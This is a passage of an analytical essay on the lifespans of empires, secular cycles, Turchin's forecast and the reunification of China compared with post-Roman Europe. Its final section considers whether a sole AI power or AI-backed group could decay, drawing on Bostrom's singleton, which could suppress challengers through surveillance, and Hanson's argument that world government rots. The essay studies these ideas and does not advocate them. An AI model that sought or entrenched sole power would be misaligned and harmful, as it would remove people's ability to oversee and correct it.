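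These studies group states conquered by a neighbor with states that broke down internally. The difference matters for unified empires, which have no equal neighbor. Ciliberti suggests that older empires are no safer than younger ones because empires constantly compete with others for the same resources. That explanation doesn't apply to an empire with no such competitor. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates Old World history on a computer. In the simulation, neighbors annexed about 70 percent of states, and the rest collapsed under population growth and elite overproduction. But the largest empires all collapsed internally, because few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

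If this is right, ageing should be much clearer among unified empires than among states in general. However, the simulation assumes that structural-demographic theory is correct, so its result is a prediction rather than evidence. Even the timing of collapse in the simulation depends on starting conditions. Small states that began with few people on a large farming plain took about 500 years to collapse, while their successors lasted only about 200 because they began with more people.

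Ciliberti also checked whether empires shrank before they fell. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by half and then kept their size until they fell, while longer-lived ones shrank during roughly the last fifth of their lives. He concludes that rare outside shocks, such as a huge invasion or a climate crisis, caused most collapses. But he measured size by counting the modern countries within an empire's borders, so he could miss the decline of an empire whose provincial governors had stopped obeying the capital, as happened in the late Tang.

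### Deciding when a state begins and ends

An empire's lifespan depends on its start and end dates, and historians often disagree about both. The eastern Roman Empire lost much of its territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century, lost its capital to crusaders in 1204 and fell to the Ottomans in 1453. Any of these could count as its end. Scheffer and colleagues used both early and late estimates to check that their result did not come from the choice of dates.

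Even with a wider range of dates, researchers must still decide which events count as the end of a state. Kemp (2024) bases the dates in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* on the usual opinion of experts, with no fixed threshold. The dataset counts both Rome's change from republic to empire and a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne as the end of a state. Ciliberti's source treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire that lasted over a thousand years, but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. Neither list separates collapses of order from other endings, so neither provides a direct test of secular cycles.

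CSER, a research center at Cambridge that hosts MOROS, also describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Under this rule, neither a coup nor a civil war that the government survived would end a state. CSER also has a separate list of 59 "mega-empires" that exceeded a million square kilometers, and it recommends analyzing all the versions. The mega-empire list is the most relevant to unified empires, although many of the empires on it faced strong rivals.

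The rules for including a state can also make states appear to age. MOROS includes only states whose institutions could function without a ruler's charisma. This is a sensible definition, but it excludes conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died. Leaving out these early failures makes the hazard for young states look lower than it was. The exclusions should mostly affect the first few decades, so they probably can't explain a rise in hazard that continues for two centuries.

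### The lengths of Chinese dynasties

Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* quotes Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, as saying that Chinese dynasties of the past two millennia lasted at most about 300 years, and that Chinese pupils learn this in middle school. The table gives the lengths of the dynasties that ruled most of China, along with some alternative counts.

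| Dynasty | Length in years | Another possible count |
|---|---|---|
| Qin | 15 | |
| Han | 421 | 210 and 195, if Wang Mang's reign separates two states |
| Western Jin | 50 | 36 after it united the country |
| Sui | 37 | 29 after it united the country |
| Tang | 289 | 137 up to the An Lushan rebellion |
| Song | 319 | 167 up to the loss of the north |
| Yuan | 97 | 89 after it united the country |
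| Ming | 276 | |
| Qing | 268 | |

A 300-year limit fits the Tang, Ming and Qing, whose lengths differ by at most 21 years. The Han exceeds the limit unless it counts as two states, and the Song exceeds it slightly. The limit also doesn't explain why the Qin and the Sui fell within two generations of uniting the country.

Counting the Han and the Song as one dynasty each, the average length is 197 years and the standard deviation is 148, or three-quarters of the average. That is much closer to what chance would produce than to a strict cycle. Five of the nine dynasties lasted more than 250 years, when two or three would be expected under a constant yearly risk of collapse, but with so few cases the excess could be luck.

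Whether Chinese dynasties became more fragile with age depends on how one counts them. The next table shows how many dynasties reached each century of existence and how many of those ended during it.

| Century of the dynasty's life | Han and Song counted whole | Han split in two, Song ended in 1127 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Second | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Third | 3 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
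| Later | 2 of 2 | none left |

On the first count, dynasties were at risk in their early years, none fell in their second century, and the risk then returned. If the Han is split and the Song is cut short, that safe period disappears, and the risk looks fairly level until it becomes overwhelming in the third century. Neither count shows the steady rise in risk that Scheffer and colleagues found across the world, though nine or ten dynasties are too few to establish any pattern firmly. Kemp describes another study that fitted a power law to the lengths of 22 Chinese dynasties. In a power law, very long lifespans are rare, but less rare than chance would make them. Taken literally, this would mean that a dynasty's risk of falling declines with age.

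Individual Chinese emperors did not lose power on a schedule. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood reports joint work with Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg on the emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. The reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, so an emperor had about a 7 percent chance of dying or losing the throne in any given year, however long he had ruled. Because the risk of natural death rises with age, other dangers were probably greater near the start of a reign. The finding covers changes of ruler both within and between dynasties, and most of these changes left the state intact.

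### How regular secular cycles are

In *Secular Cycles*, Turchin and Nefedov tested whether instability clusters in particular phases, rather than whether states fall at a particular age. For each society, they compared how often revolts, civil wars and similar events occurred when the population was growing and when it was declining. Instability was several times more common during the declines.

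This result is useful because random unrest would have been spread more evenly. But it doesn't show what caused the unrest. Civil war itself reduces the population, so violence should coincide with population decline even if population growth didn't help start it. The test would be more convincing if it compared violence with population pressure several decades earlier.

The doubts that Insight Turkey and Slate Star Codex raised about the book's measurements also apply here. A second researcher could address part of the problem by dating the population phases without seeing the record of unrest.

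The cycles in the book also vary in length, from 155 years in Muscovite Russia to 335 in Plantagenet England by Turchin and Nefedov's own dates. The eight cycles average about 272 years with a standard deviation of 63, so they are far more regular than the lifespans of empires. But some of this regularity follows from the definition of a cycle, which must contain phases of growth, stagnation and crisis, each usually lasting decades. No cycle could be as short as the Qin dynasty, which lasted 15 years.

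For predicting a crisis, the time from the start of a cycle to its crisis matters more, and this ranged from 105 years in Muscovy to 285 in Romanov Russia. A forecaster who knew only that a cycle had begun 120 years ago could not tell whether the crisis had already started or was more than 150 years away.

Cycles elsewhere look similarly irregular. Kemp reports that the Pueblo maize farmers of the American Southwest had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE. The intervals average about two centuries but range from 140 to 255 years. Before these crises, the Pueblo population took longer to recover from droughts and other shocks, a pattern known as critical slowing down. If other societies show the same pattern, slowing recovery would be a better warning of crisis than a society's age.

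A common shape also doesn't imply a common schedule. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted one equation to the territory of 14 empires, from the Mongol Empire to Nazi Germany:

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

Here x is territory, t is time measured from the empire's peak, r sets the speed of expansion and α sets how fast the burden of administration grows. Before the peak, t is negative, so the expression in brackets is positive and the empire expands. After the peak, the burden outweighs the gains and the empire shrinks.

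The equation therefore assumes that every empire declines. All 14 empires in the sample did, but only because the sample includes none that hadn't. Each empire also has its own values of r and α, so the same curve can describe a decline over centuries or over a few years. The value of α is about 7 percent a year for Britain and about 2 percent for the Qing. Roman and colleagues also removed some abrupt losses that they thought were artifacts of record-keeping, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822. But Brazil declared independence in 1822, so this loss was real, and removing it makes the decline look more gradual than it was.

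### The forecast for the 2010s

In 2010 Turchin made his best-known prediction, that instability would grow in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade. He did not base it on a fixed schedule. According to the research summary on his website, he measured the components of the American political stress index up to 2010 and used a computer model to project the index forward. Another group did a similar study of the United Kingdom.

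Turchin also found signs of regularity in American history. In 2012 he published a database of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and other violent events between 1780 and 2010. He used spectral analysis, which breaks an irregular series into waves of different lengths. He found one long wave of violence in the second half of the nineteenth century, with peaceful periods on either side, and a shorter wave with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. If the 50-year spacing held, the next peak would come around 2020.

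This pattern is weak evidence for a regular schedule. The 230-year record contains only one long wave, and three peaks give only two intervals. A 50-year cycle that peaked in 1870 should also have peaked around 1820, in a quarter-century that Turchin himself describes as peaceful.

In August 2020 Turchin and Korotayev assessed the forecast using an international archive of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically during the decade in the United States, the United Kingdom and several other large Western European countries. Turchin had made the prediction publicly and in advance, which most historical theories don't do. The storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 seemed to many readers to confirm the forecast.

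However, the people who made the forecast also judged it, and they used a broad definition of instability. The American database counted violence in which someone died, whereas many demonstrations are peaceful and legal. A rise in protest may be a sign of dissatisfaction without being a sign that a state is close to losing control. The increase across so many countries could also have had a common cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones and social media, which made protests easier to organize.

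In *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), Zeng, Blank and Schroeder offer a rival to Turchin's model. They agree with Turchin that inequality produces political tension, and that Donald Trump's presidency and the rise of European populist parties marked a destabilizing shift. But they note that others trace populism to the end of the postwar boom in the 1970s and 1980s. They expect the main danger to come from ageing populations rather than a struggle among elites.

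Zeng and colleagues think governments will find it politically hard to raise taxes to cover the growing cost of pensions and health care. The model, which covers the United States, Sweden, India and China, projects that China's working-age share of the population will fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, compared with about four points at most in the United States and two in Sweden and India. They therefore think a spending crisis in China, with social tensions in the other countries, is more likely than the political breakdown Turchin predicts.

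The two models overlap because Turchin's index also includes fiscal distress, so unrest in the United States alone would not show which is right. China is a better test, because a fiscal crisis there without a surge of counter-elites would strengthen Zeng and colleagues' explanation. Their projections run to 2050, so most of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

### What one correct forecast can prove

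A forecast supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made the event less likely. Suppose unrest had an 80 percent chance of rising in the 2010s if structural-demographic theory is correct, while someone with no theory would have put the chance at 50 percent, since unrest either rises or falls. A rise then multiplies the odds in favor of the theory by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A reader who had thought the theory 50 percent likely to be correct would raise that to about 62 percent.

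Several forecasts can provide much stronger evidence than one, even if some fail. If the same theory made ten independent predictions with these probabilities and got eight right, the odds would rise to about 7 to 1, or 87 percent. The Western countries in the 2020 assessment aren't independent tests, because they share trade, news and financial crises. A success in one country also can't show which part of the index made the forecast accurate, or whether a crisis will return two centuries later.

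Turchin writes that reform, new coalitions and institutional changes can relieve the pressure that leads to a crisis, so a crisis isn't inevitable even if the broad pattern recurs. A forecaster should therefore say beforehand which reforms would be large enough to prevent one.

Recent work on modern states suggests that forecasters may be able to identify vulnerable countries but not date their crises. *Candidacy and Trigger* (Sestak 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares the years before 29 national crises with 60 periods of stability. Given one pre-crisis period and one stable period, a statistical model using inequality, health, governance, debt and market data identified the pre-crisis period about 91 percent of the time. Much of the difference was already visible ten years before the crisis. But Sestak's equation for how inequality changes from year to year predicted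 nothing useful, and the study found no sign of critical slowing down before the crises. Sestak concludes that long-standing weaknesses make a country vulnerable, while outside shocks determine when it falls.

The comparison makes prediction look easier than it is, because all 60 stable periods come from 12 countries chosen for their stability. Many countries are neither so safe nor about to fail. The crises also vary widely, from Syria's civil war to South Korea's 1997 currency crisis and the peaceful division of Czechoslovakia. Sestak did not measure elite overproduction, so the comparison does not test Turchin's index.

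Sestak has also published a list of the 20 countries most at risk and the 20 safest according to his model, to be checked against events between 2026 and 2036. A crisis in one of the safest countries or continued calm in most of the riskiest would be equally clear evidence against the model.

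## Why China was reunified and the Roman West was not

A crisis removes many of the strains that caused it, so structural-demographic theory predicts that order will return. But order can return in several small states as easily as in one large one. China and western Europe both recovered after their first great empires fell, yet only China became a unified empire again.

### How breakdown relieves the strain

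War, famine and disease leave more land for each survivor, so wages rise and farmers again produce a surplus that a state can tax. Many members of the elite die or lose their estates. A new ruler can then set new taxes and give the vacant posts to his own followers.

In China the loss of life was often enormous. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) cites an estimate that the population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest. The fall of the Mongol dynasty may have reduced the population again by up to a quarter. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe, though all such figures are very uncertain. Most of the victims died of disease and hunger rather than in battle.

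Turchin's demographic-fiscal model gives a rough estimate of how long such a loss delays the next deficit. With the values used earlier, the state runs a deficit once the population passes 75 percent of what the land can support. If a third of the people die at that point, the population drops to 50 percent. It then takes about 55 years to return to 75 percent, assuming a growth rate of 2 percent a year on empty land. Real populations usually grew more slowly, so the delay would have been longer.

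The change from the Ming to the Qing relieved several pressures at once. A rebel army under Li Zicheng overthrew the Ming in 1644, and the Manchus defeated Li and took Beijing the same year. They suppressed the remaining Ming loyalists, claimed the Mandate of Heaven and restored a central hierarchy of councils and ministries. The huge Ming imperial clan lost the state stipends its members had lived on. But the Manchus brought their own elite and reserved many high posts for it.

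The state's finances took almost four decades to recover, and steady surpluses began only after 1681. There is less evidence that pressure on the land eased. Orlandi and colleagues use population figures of 120 million for 1600 and 125 million for 1700, so land per head in 1700 was no higher than under the late Ming. Yet output per head was at its peak, and no great rebellion followed for most of a century. Either the estimate for 1600 is too low, which is quite possible, or better government and growing trade mattered more to the early Qing than empty land did.

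### Reform without collapse

A government can also relieve the pressure before order breaks down. It can raise taxes on people who can afford them, find work for frustrated candidates or improve the living standards of the poor. In Turchin's model, doubling tax revenue per head from 0.5 to 1 moves the deficit line from 50 to 75 percent of carrying capacity. This delays the deficit by about 55 years, as long as the death of a third of the population does in the example above.

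Orlandi and colleagues, some of whom work on the Seshat databank, write that societies enter crises in similar ways but leave them in very different ones. Reform, revolution, population decline or foreign conquest can relieve the pressure. The most common outcome is revolution, civil war or both, and successful reform occurs in only a minority of cases.

These outcomes are hard to count because they overlap. The end of the Ming involved a revolt, a fall in population and a conquest, so a researcher could list it under any of the three. A list of crises probably also leaves out some governments that reformed early, because nothing dramatic happened there, so reform may succeed more often than such a list suggests.

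Still, Orlandi and colleagues give a good reason why reform so often fails. Elites and ordinary taxpayers resist new taxes, and a state that has already lost money and public trust is poorly equipped to overcome that resistance. Even in Russia, their example of successful reform, revolutions followed in 1905 and 1917, so the reforms of the 1860s may have postponed the crisis rather than prevented it.

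### Why recovery does not restore unity

The end of the Han shows that relief from population pressure can't reunite an empire by itself. Official records put China's population at more than 50 million before the collapse and 7 million in the third century. The later figure is too low because the state had lost track of many people, and Ko and colleagues prefer a modern estimate of 23 million. Even by that estimate, the population had fallen by more than half, and land was plentiful. Yet China remained divided until 589, except for a few decades after 280 under the Western Jin.

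Each successor state gets the same relief that a whole empire would. A kingdom with a third of the old territory also has more land per head, fewer elites and a chance to rebuild its finances. In *Secular Cycles*, England and France each go through their own cycles for centuries without either absorbing the other.

China's lasting reunification came 369 years after the Han fell. The last Roman emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, and 367 years later, in 843, Charlemagne's grandsons divided the largest empire western Europe had seen since Rome. Ko and colleagues report that Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. Over the whole period from the first century to 1800, fewer than 80 states ruled any part of China.

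The Han empire broke up along natural barriers. *Topological Signatures of Imperial Collapse and Fragmentation* (2026) models it as a network of places joined by routes. Under the Han, the mountain ranges make travel harder but don't divide the network. After 184 CE, when a great rebellion broke out, crossing them becomes so difficult that the network separates into three regions, matching the kingdoms of Wei in the north, Shu in Sichuan and Wu in the southeast. The mountains had not changed, so the terrain can explain where the empire split, but not when it split or whether it would reunite.

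### How many years China was united

Scholars disagree about how often China was united. In *China's Repeated Reunifications*, Ebrey (2017) counts six long-lasting unified states, defined as those that controlled both the Yellow River and Yangzi regions and lasted at least eighty years. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui uses a much stricter standard. In *How China Was Ruled* (The American Interest, 2008), she argues that a dynasty's founding date is a poor guide to when it united the country, because fighting often went on for years before and after.

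Hui follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining an effective state as one that monopolizes armed force in its territory. She therefore subtracts the years in which troops of the previous dynasty were still fighting, regional leaders kept their own armies or peasants were in organized revolt. For territory, she uses the historical geographer Ge Jianxiong's proposed minimum, the heartland that the Qin controlled in 214 BCE. This excludes Manchuria, Mongolia, Central Asia and Tibet.

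Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, cite a count between these two.

| Count | Period | Years united | Share of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrey's six states, added up from her dates | 221 BCE–1911 | 1,568 | 74% |
| Total used by Ko and colleagues | 221 BCE–1911 | 1,418 | 67% |
| Total cited by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues | 221 BCE–1911 | 1,142 | 54% |
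| Hui, using Ge's territory | 221 BCE–2000 | 936 | 42% |

In *How Tilly’s State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, Hui concludes that unity was not China's normal condition and criticizes the sociologist Charles Tilly for writing that empire was the norm. Before 221 BCE, she points out, China was a system of warring territorial states much like early modern Europe, with shifting alliances and a balance of power. Even the word for China, *zhongguo*, originally meant "central states" in the plural. In *Ge Jianxiong on unity and division in China's history*, Ge argues that unity itself does not cause the social ills of unified regimes.

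Hui's count is a good corrective to the list of dynasties, but it doesn't remove the contrast with Europe. By her standard, Rome would also lose many years of unity to civil wars and revolts, and western Europe would have no united years since 476. On the strictest count, China was united less than half the time, but it was reunified repeatedly, which still needs an explanation.

### Geography

The best-known geographic explanation is Jared Diamond's "fractured-land" hypothesis that mountains, forests and an indented coastline kept Europe divided. One objection is that China is more mountainous. More than a third of China proper, the farming country south of the Great Wall, lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

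Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested whether the location of the mountains matters more than their number. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of 28 kilometers, or about a day's walk. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs to 1500 CE in 500 steps of five years.

In each step, neighboring hexagons may come into conflict, and productive land attracts more conflict than poor land. If two states go to war, the chance that state i takes the disputed hexagon from state j is

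π = Y_i / [(Y_i + Y_j)(1 + g)]

Here Y is the total farming productivity of a state, and g measures how much rough ground, heat or cold hinders an attack. A state three times as productive as its neighbor wins 75 percent of their wars on easy ground, where g is 0. In very rugged country, where g is 2, it wins 25 percent, its neighbor wins 8 percent, and two wars in three change nothing. Hexagons on a state's border can also break away, most often where the ground is difficult and the border is long.

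The researchers ran the simulation 30 times and measured unity by squaring each state's share of the territory and adding the squares. A single state holding all the territory scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. China passed 0.5 after about 300 steps and approached 1 by the end, while Europe was still as low as 0.2. The researchers then removed parts of the geography to see which mattered.

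| What the researchers removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Heat and cold as obstacles | China still unifies faster, though Europe becomes less divided than before |
| All obstacles, including the sea | Europe unifies too, but a few centuries after China |
| Differences in farming productivity | Almost no change |
| All obstacles and all differences in productivity | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

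Either mountains or the location of good farmland is therefore enough to produce the contrast between China and Europe. Both explanations depend on the North China Plain, a large, flat and fertile area around the lower Yellow River. Whoever controls it has more resources than the ruler of any other region of China, and three other productive plains are nearby. Europe has several core regions of similar size, such as France, Spain and Italy, separated by mountains or sea.

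According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, all ten dynasties that ruled most or all of China proper began north of the Yangzi. In the Three Kingdoms period, Wu and Shu together could resist Wei only until the north recovered from its wars. The researchers suggest that weaker states in China tended to join the strongest one because they had no second core around which to organize resistance, whereas European states formed alliances against the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon.

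But this last point is a conjecture, because the simulation contains no alliances. According to a comparison of eight historical systems of states that Hui cites, attempts to balance against the strongest power were weak in all eight. If that is right, the failure of China's weaker states to hold out was normal, and Europe's success was unusual.

The simulation also explains unification better than reunification. States in it can lose land only at their borders, so an empire never collapses at the center as the Han did, and China, once united, tends to stay united. The researchers found that an empire like Rome's appears only under special conditions, and they attribute Rome's rise largely to contingent advantages such as its alliances with other Italian cities. This is a strong reason not to expect a second Rome, since similar luck would have had to recur.

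Transport routes within the two empires, however, suggest that China was harder to hold together, which makes its repeated reunification more surprising. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) compares models of these routes by removing the slowest links step by step. When only links of a day's journey or less remain, the Chinese network breaks into fragments of at most 20 places each, while the Roman network keeps one large connected part because ships could cross the Mediterranean cheaply.

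The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. The sea made it easy to move grain and troops around an empire that already controlled every shore, but it made conquest harder for any state that didn't. The simulation assumes that a state can use only a third of its resources across water. After the Arab conquests of the seventh and eighth centuries, no single power held all the Mediterranean coasts again.

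### The threat from the steppe

Other researchers explain the difference by the steppe north of China, whose mounted nomads raided farming states for two thousand years. Turchin proposed in 2009 that these raids created large empires. Farmers needed bigger states to defend themselves, and nomads needed bigger confederations to attack those states, so each side's growth forced the other to grow. Most large historical empires did arise near the edge of the Eurasian steppe.

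*Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) examines a 2013 simulation by Turchin and colleagues based on a similar idea. In it, horse warfare spreads outward from the steppe, and where war is intense, only societies with norms and institutions that hold large groups together survive. The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in the historical data, but it lost its predictive power when military technology started in random places instead of on the steppe. Horse warfare and distance from the steppe were the best single predictors. These results are good evidence about where large states formed, but not about why a fallen state formed again.

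Ko and colleagues also consider the direction of the threat. They model a continent as a line with enemies at one end or both. In the model, an army's cost rises with the square of its strength, and its strength falls with distance from the capital. A state survives only if its taxes cover the cost of its army.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the direction of threats matters. Suppose a continent yields 100 in taxes and an army costs the square of its strength. If a severe threat at one end requires an army of strength 8, a single empire can put its capital near that frontier, pay 64 and have 36 left. If two equal states share the continent and don't fight each other, the exposed one collects only 50 and goes bankrupt. Suppose instead that there are weaker threats at both ends, each requiring a strength of 4. Two states with capitals near their own frontiers pay 16 each,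 or 32 in total. A single empire must defend both ends from the middle, and if its army loses 5 points of strength over the distance, it needs an army of strength 9, which costs 81.

China resembles the first case and Europe the second. Before 1800 every major invasion of China came from the north, whereas Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east. The locations of capitals also fit. By Ko and colleagues' count, either Chang'an or Beijing, both near the northern frontier, was the capital for 84 percent of the years China was unified. Roman emperors, with enemies on several frontiers, left Rome for cities such as Trier, Milan and Nicomedia. Ko and colleagues argue that empires with several equally important military centers tended to break apart, as Rome did.

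Ko and colleagues tested the theory on Chinese data for each decade from 220 BCE to 1839. On average, China suffered 2.5 nomadic attacks a decade. An additional attack lowered the probability of unity in the same decade by 1.2 percentage points but raised it by about 2 points in the next. Because unity tends to persist, they calculate that each additional attack raised its probability by 6.3 points in the long run. A second method gave 8.3 points. A third, which used droughts and floods to isolate the effect of the attacks, gave 20.4, but they advise caution because weather could have affected unity in other ways.

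The size of this effect is much less certain than these figures suggest. The two short-run effects add up to less than one point, and the long-run effect is about eight times that because unity tends to persist. The same formula gives smaller effects when applied to the study's other published results. The effect is 3.7 points with added controls for weather, a time trend and the periods when nomads ruled the north. It falls to 1.6 points with a further control for whether a nomadic empire existed, although such an empire is itself part of the threat.

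Chen and Ma, in *States and wars*, reach a partly similar conclusion using yearly data from 221 BCE to 1911. Internal rebellions and wars between nomads and farming states strengthened unification, while wars between farming states entrenched division. The last result is partly true by definition, since farming states can fight one another only when more than one exists.

The long division after the Han is hard for the defensive version of the theory to explain. Nomadic peoples conquered the north in the early fourth century and ruled it until 589. An extreme threat from the steppe had helped to break China up, and the country stayed divided for over 270 years. Reunification eventually came from the north, where rulers of steppe origin had built strong cavalry armies. The Mongols and the Manchus later united China by conquering it. In these cases, China was united by conquerors from the steppe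 rather than by farmers joining in defense against it, and the statistics don't separate the two.

The theory also does not explain why Europe stayed divided. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states kept growing even as the threats to western Europe receded after the eleventh century. They suggest that the earlier division had by then allowed independent cities and a powerful papacy to develop, and that both resisted would-be emperors.

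### Institutions, script and the ideal of unity

Chinese states also inherited much from earlier empires. The Qin had standardized the written characters, which educated people could read whatever language they spoke. Later dynasties recruited officials through examinations on a common set of classics. Rulers of a divided China usually claimed the right to rule all of it. *Ancient China as an Empire* stresses this ideal of "Great Unification" and points out that China, with a territory about the size of Europe, has never broken up permanently.

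Europe had counterparts to most of these inheritances. Latin remained the written language of church and government in the West for centuries after Rome fell. The ideal of empire also survived. The pope crowned Charlemagne emperor in 800, and German rulers kept the title until 1806. A shared script and a memory of unity may help a conqueror govern, but they were not enough to produce a conqueror who could reunify the West.

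Ideals also had little to do with how Chinese rulers won. The Qin slaughtered enemy soldiers in large numbers and broke up rival alliances with bribery and deception. Hui cites a Chinese military chronology with 3,756 campaigns between 770 BCE and 1911, and concludes that war rather than Confucian virtue unified China. The ideal of unity may still have made rival courts less willing to accept permanent division, but that is hard to test.

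The examinations can't explain the reunification of 589, because they began under the Sui, the dynasty that carried it out. They may explain why later divisions were shorter. According to Ko and colleagues, the examinations gradually weakened the great local families who had been powerful enough to resist the court. But the system needed centuries of united rule to mature before it could help keep China united.

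The two cases differ more clearly in taxation. In his 2019 book *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel emphasizes that the kings who took over the western provinces increasingly rewarded their soldiers with land instead of pay. The Roman land tax declined, and power passed to landowners. In northern China, conquerors kept or revived the practice of registering households to tax and conscript them. From 485, the Northern Wei, a dynasty of steppe origin, allotted land to registered farmers in return for taxes and labor. A king who depends on his landowners for troops can't easily conquer a continent or keep what he conquers.

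### Which conditions survive the comparison

The table sets the proposed conditions against the two cases.

| Condition | China after the Han | Western Europe after Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and more land per head | Yes | Yes |
| Shared written language | Yes | Yes |
| Rulers who claimed the old empire | Yes | Yes |
| One region with more resources than any other | Yes, the North China Plain | No |
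| A state that could tax and conscript directly | Rebuilt in the north | Mostly lost |
| Main outside threat from one direction | Yes | No |

The first three conditions were present in both places, so they can't explain why the outcomes differed, though they may still be necessary. Any of the last three could explain the difference, but two cases are too few to show which mattered most. Researchers don't treat these explanations as rivals. Koyama and Sng, for example, co-wrote both the geographic study and the one about the steppe.

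The timing of China's reunification helps narrow the choice among the three explanations. The steppe threat lasted throughout the division, so it can't have been enough to reunify China, and in the geographic simulation China unifies almost as fast without it. That makes it the weakest of the three. A dominant core was not enough either. The Former Qin, a northern state, controlled the whole north in 383 but lost a battle at the Fei River when it tried to take the south. The Northern Wei ruled the north from 439 to 534 and never conquered the south.

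By 589 the north had strengthened its system of taxation and conscription. It had also taken Sichuan in 553, which let it attack down the Yangzi as well as across it. The reunification of 280 had followed the same order, with the north conquering Shu in Sichuan first and Wu seventeen years later. The comparison therefore best supports three conditions for reunification: a core region richer than its rivals, a single government able to tax and conscript there, and opponents too weak or isolated to hold out together.

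Those conditions made conquest possible but did not ensure that the new regime would last. Lai (2002) argues that the longer the disorder before a unification, the sooner the new regime falls, because its rulers face strong separatist forces and a war-damaged population, and often overrate their power. The Qin lasted 15 years after more than 250 years of war between states, and the Sui lasted 29 years after more than 270 years of division. The Western Jin fits this pattern less well, since it held China together for only a few decades after a much shorter division.

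The Han reunited China within four years of the Qin's fall. The Tang took over from the Sui after several years of civil war and kept the Sui system of land allotment and taxation. Charlemagne's heirs inherited no general land tax and depended on the loyalty of landowners. In 843 they divided the empire among themselves.

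## Whether a sole AI power could decay in the same ways

Unified empires depended on people at every level. Farmers produced the surplus, soldiers and officials carried out the ruler's orders, and every ruler eventually had to leave the throne to someone else. A sole AI power might need people much less, depending on whether it was an autonomous AI system pursuing its goals without human direction or a human group commanding AI systems. The members of such a group would still grow old, have families and quarrel.

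Neither exists, so nobody can measure how either would age. The evidence comes from the history of other institutions and from arguments about what engineers could build.

### Bostrom's singleton

The closest existing concept is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

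A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A machine could enforce a few background rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed in daily life. Bostrom therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would be as rigid and inefficient as a large human bureaucracy.

The Qing could tax their subjects and administer their provinces, but they couldn't prevent the Taiping rebellion. They had the second of Bostrom's powers, control over their domain, but lacked the first, the ability to prevent threats to their rule. A singleton has both by definition, so we can't use the concept to show that a real AI power would be safe from revolt. A sole AI power has no rival that can challenge it, but it might weaken enough for a rival to do so.

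Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He adds that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and similar technologies let it stop internal challengers. He also says that a badly governed singleton would have no outside societies to compete with or learn from. Today, a state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Its people may emigrate, its engineers may adopt foreign technology, and its reformers can point to better-run countries. In a singleton, bad government would be harder to correct but less likely to end in conquest, so a sole AI power could decay for a long time without falling.

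### Hanson's case for decay

The economist Robin Hanson raises the possibility of decay in *Will World Government Rot?*, an essay about global governance rather than AI. He observes that some systems improve while others decay. Life on Earth keeps accumulating innovations, but individual organisms age and die. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less.

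Software is his clearest example of decay. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers. These haphazard changes make its parts depend on one another, so each later change takes more work. Programmers can restore some flexibility by reorganizing the code, but owners almost always discard large systems eventually and have new ones written from scratch. Legal systems also become more complex and harder to change, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law.

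Size makes the problem worse because the number of possible links grows faster than the number of parts. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could affect each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Good designers prevent most of these links, so Hanson asks whether a simple, modular government would avoid decay.

He also gives a political reason. When outside competition weakens, a government is freer to focus on internal conflicts and rent seeking (using power to take wealth instead of creating it). It can also suppress dissent and entrench itself. For empires, he cites *Secular Cycles*, and in December 2023 he added a note on Scheffer and colleagues' finding that a state's risk of ending rose with its age. But he doesn't claim to prove that world government would decay. He ends the essay by asking whether global governance is more like an open field of competitors or an ageing organism.

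Some of his examples support him less than others. He reports that old firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to die, so their decay doesn't shorten their lives. *Secular Cycles* describes recovery as well as decline, and most of the societies in it had strong rivals. Outside competition can also weaken a government, as in Zhou's model of China, where a strong foreign enemy made revolt at home more likely.

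The argument about rent seeking applies directly to a human group commanding AI, because its members would have private interests. The comparison with software is more relevant to an autonomous AI system, because code can become tangled even if no part of the system has interests of its own. But an AI system that could program well might reorganize or rewrite itself with far less effort than human programmers would need. Each rewrite would carry some risk of changing its goals by mistake. Hanson doesn't discuss AI, so this application of his argument is an inference.

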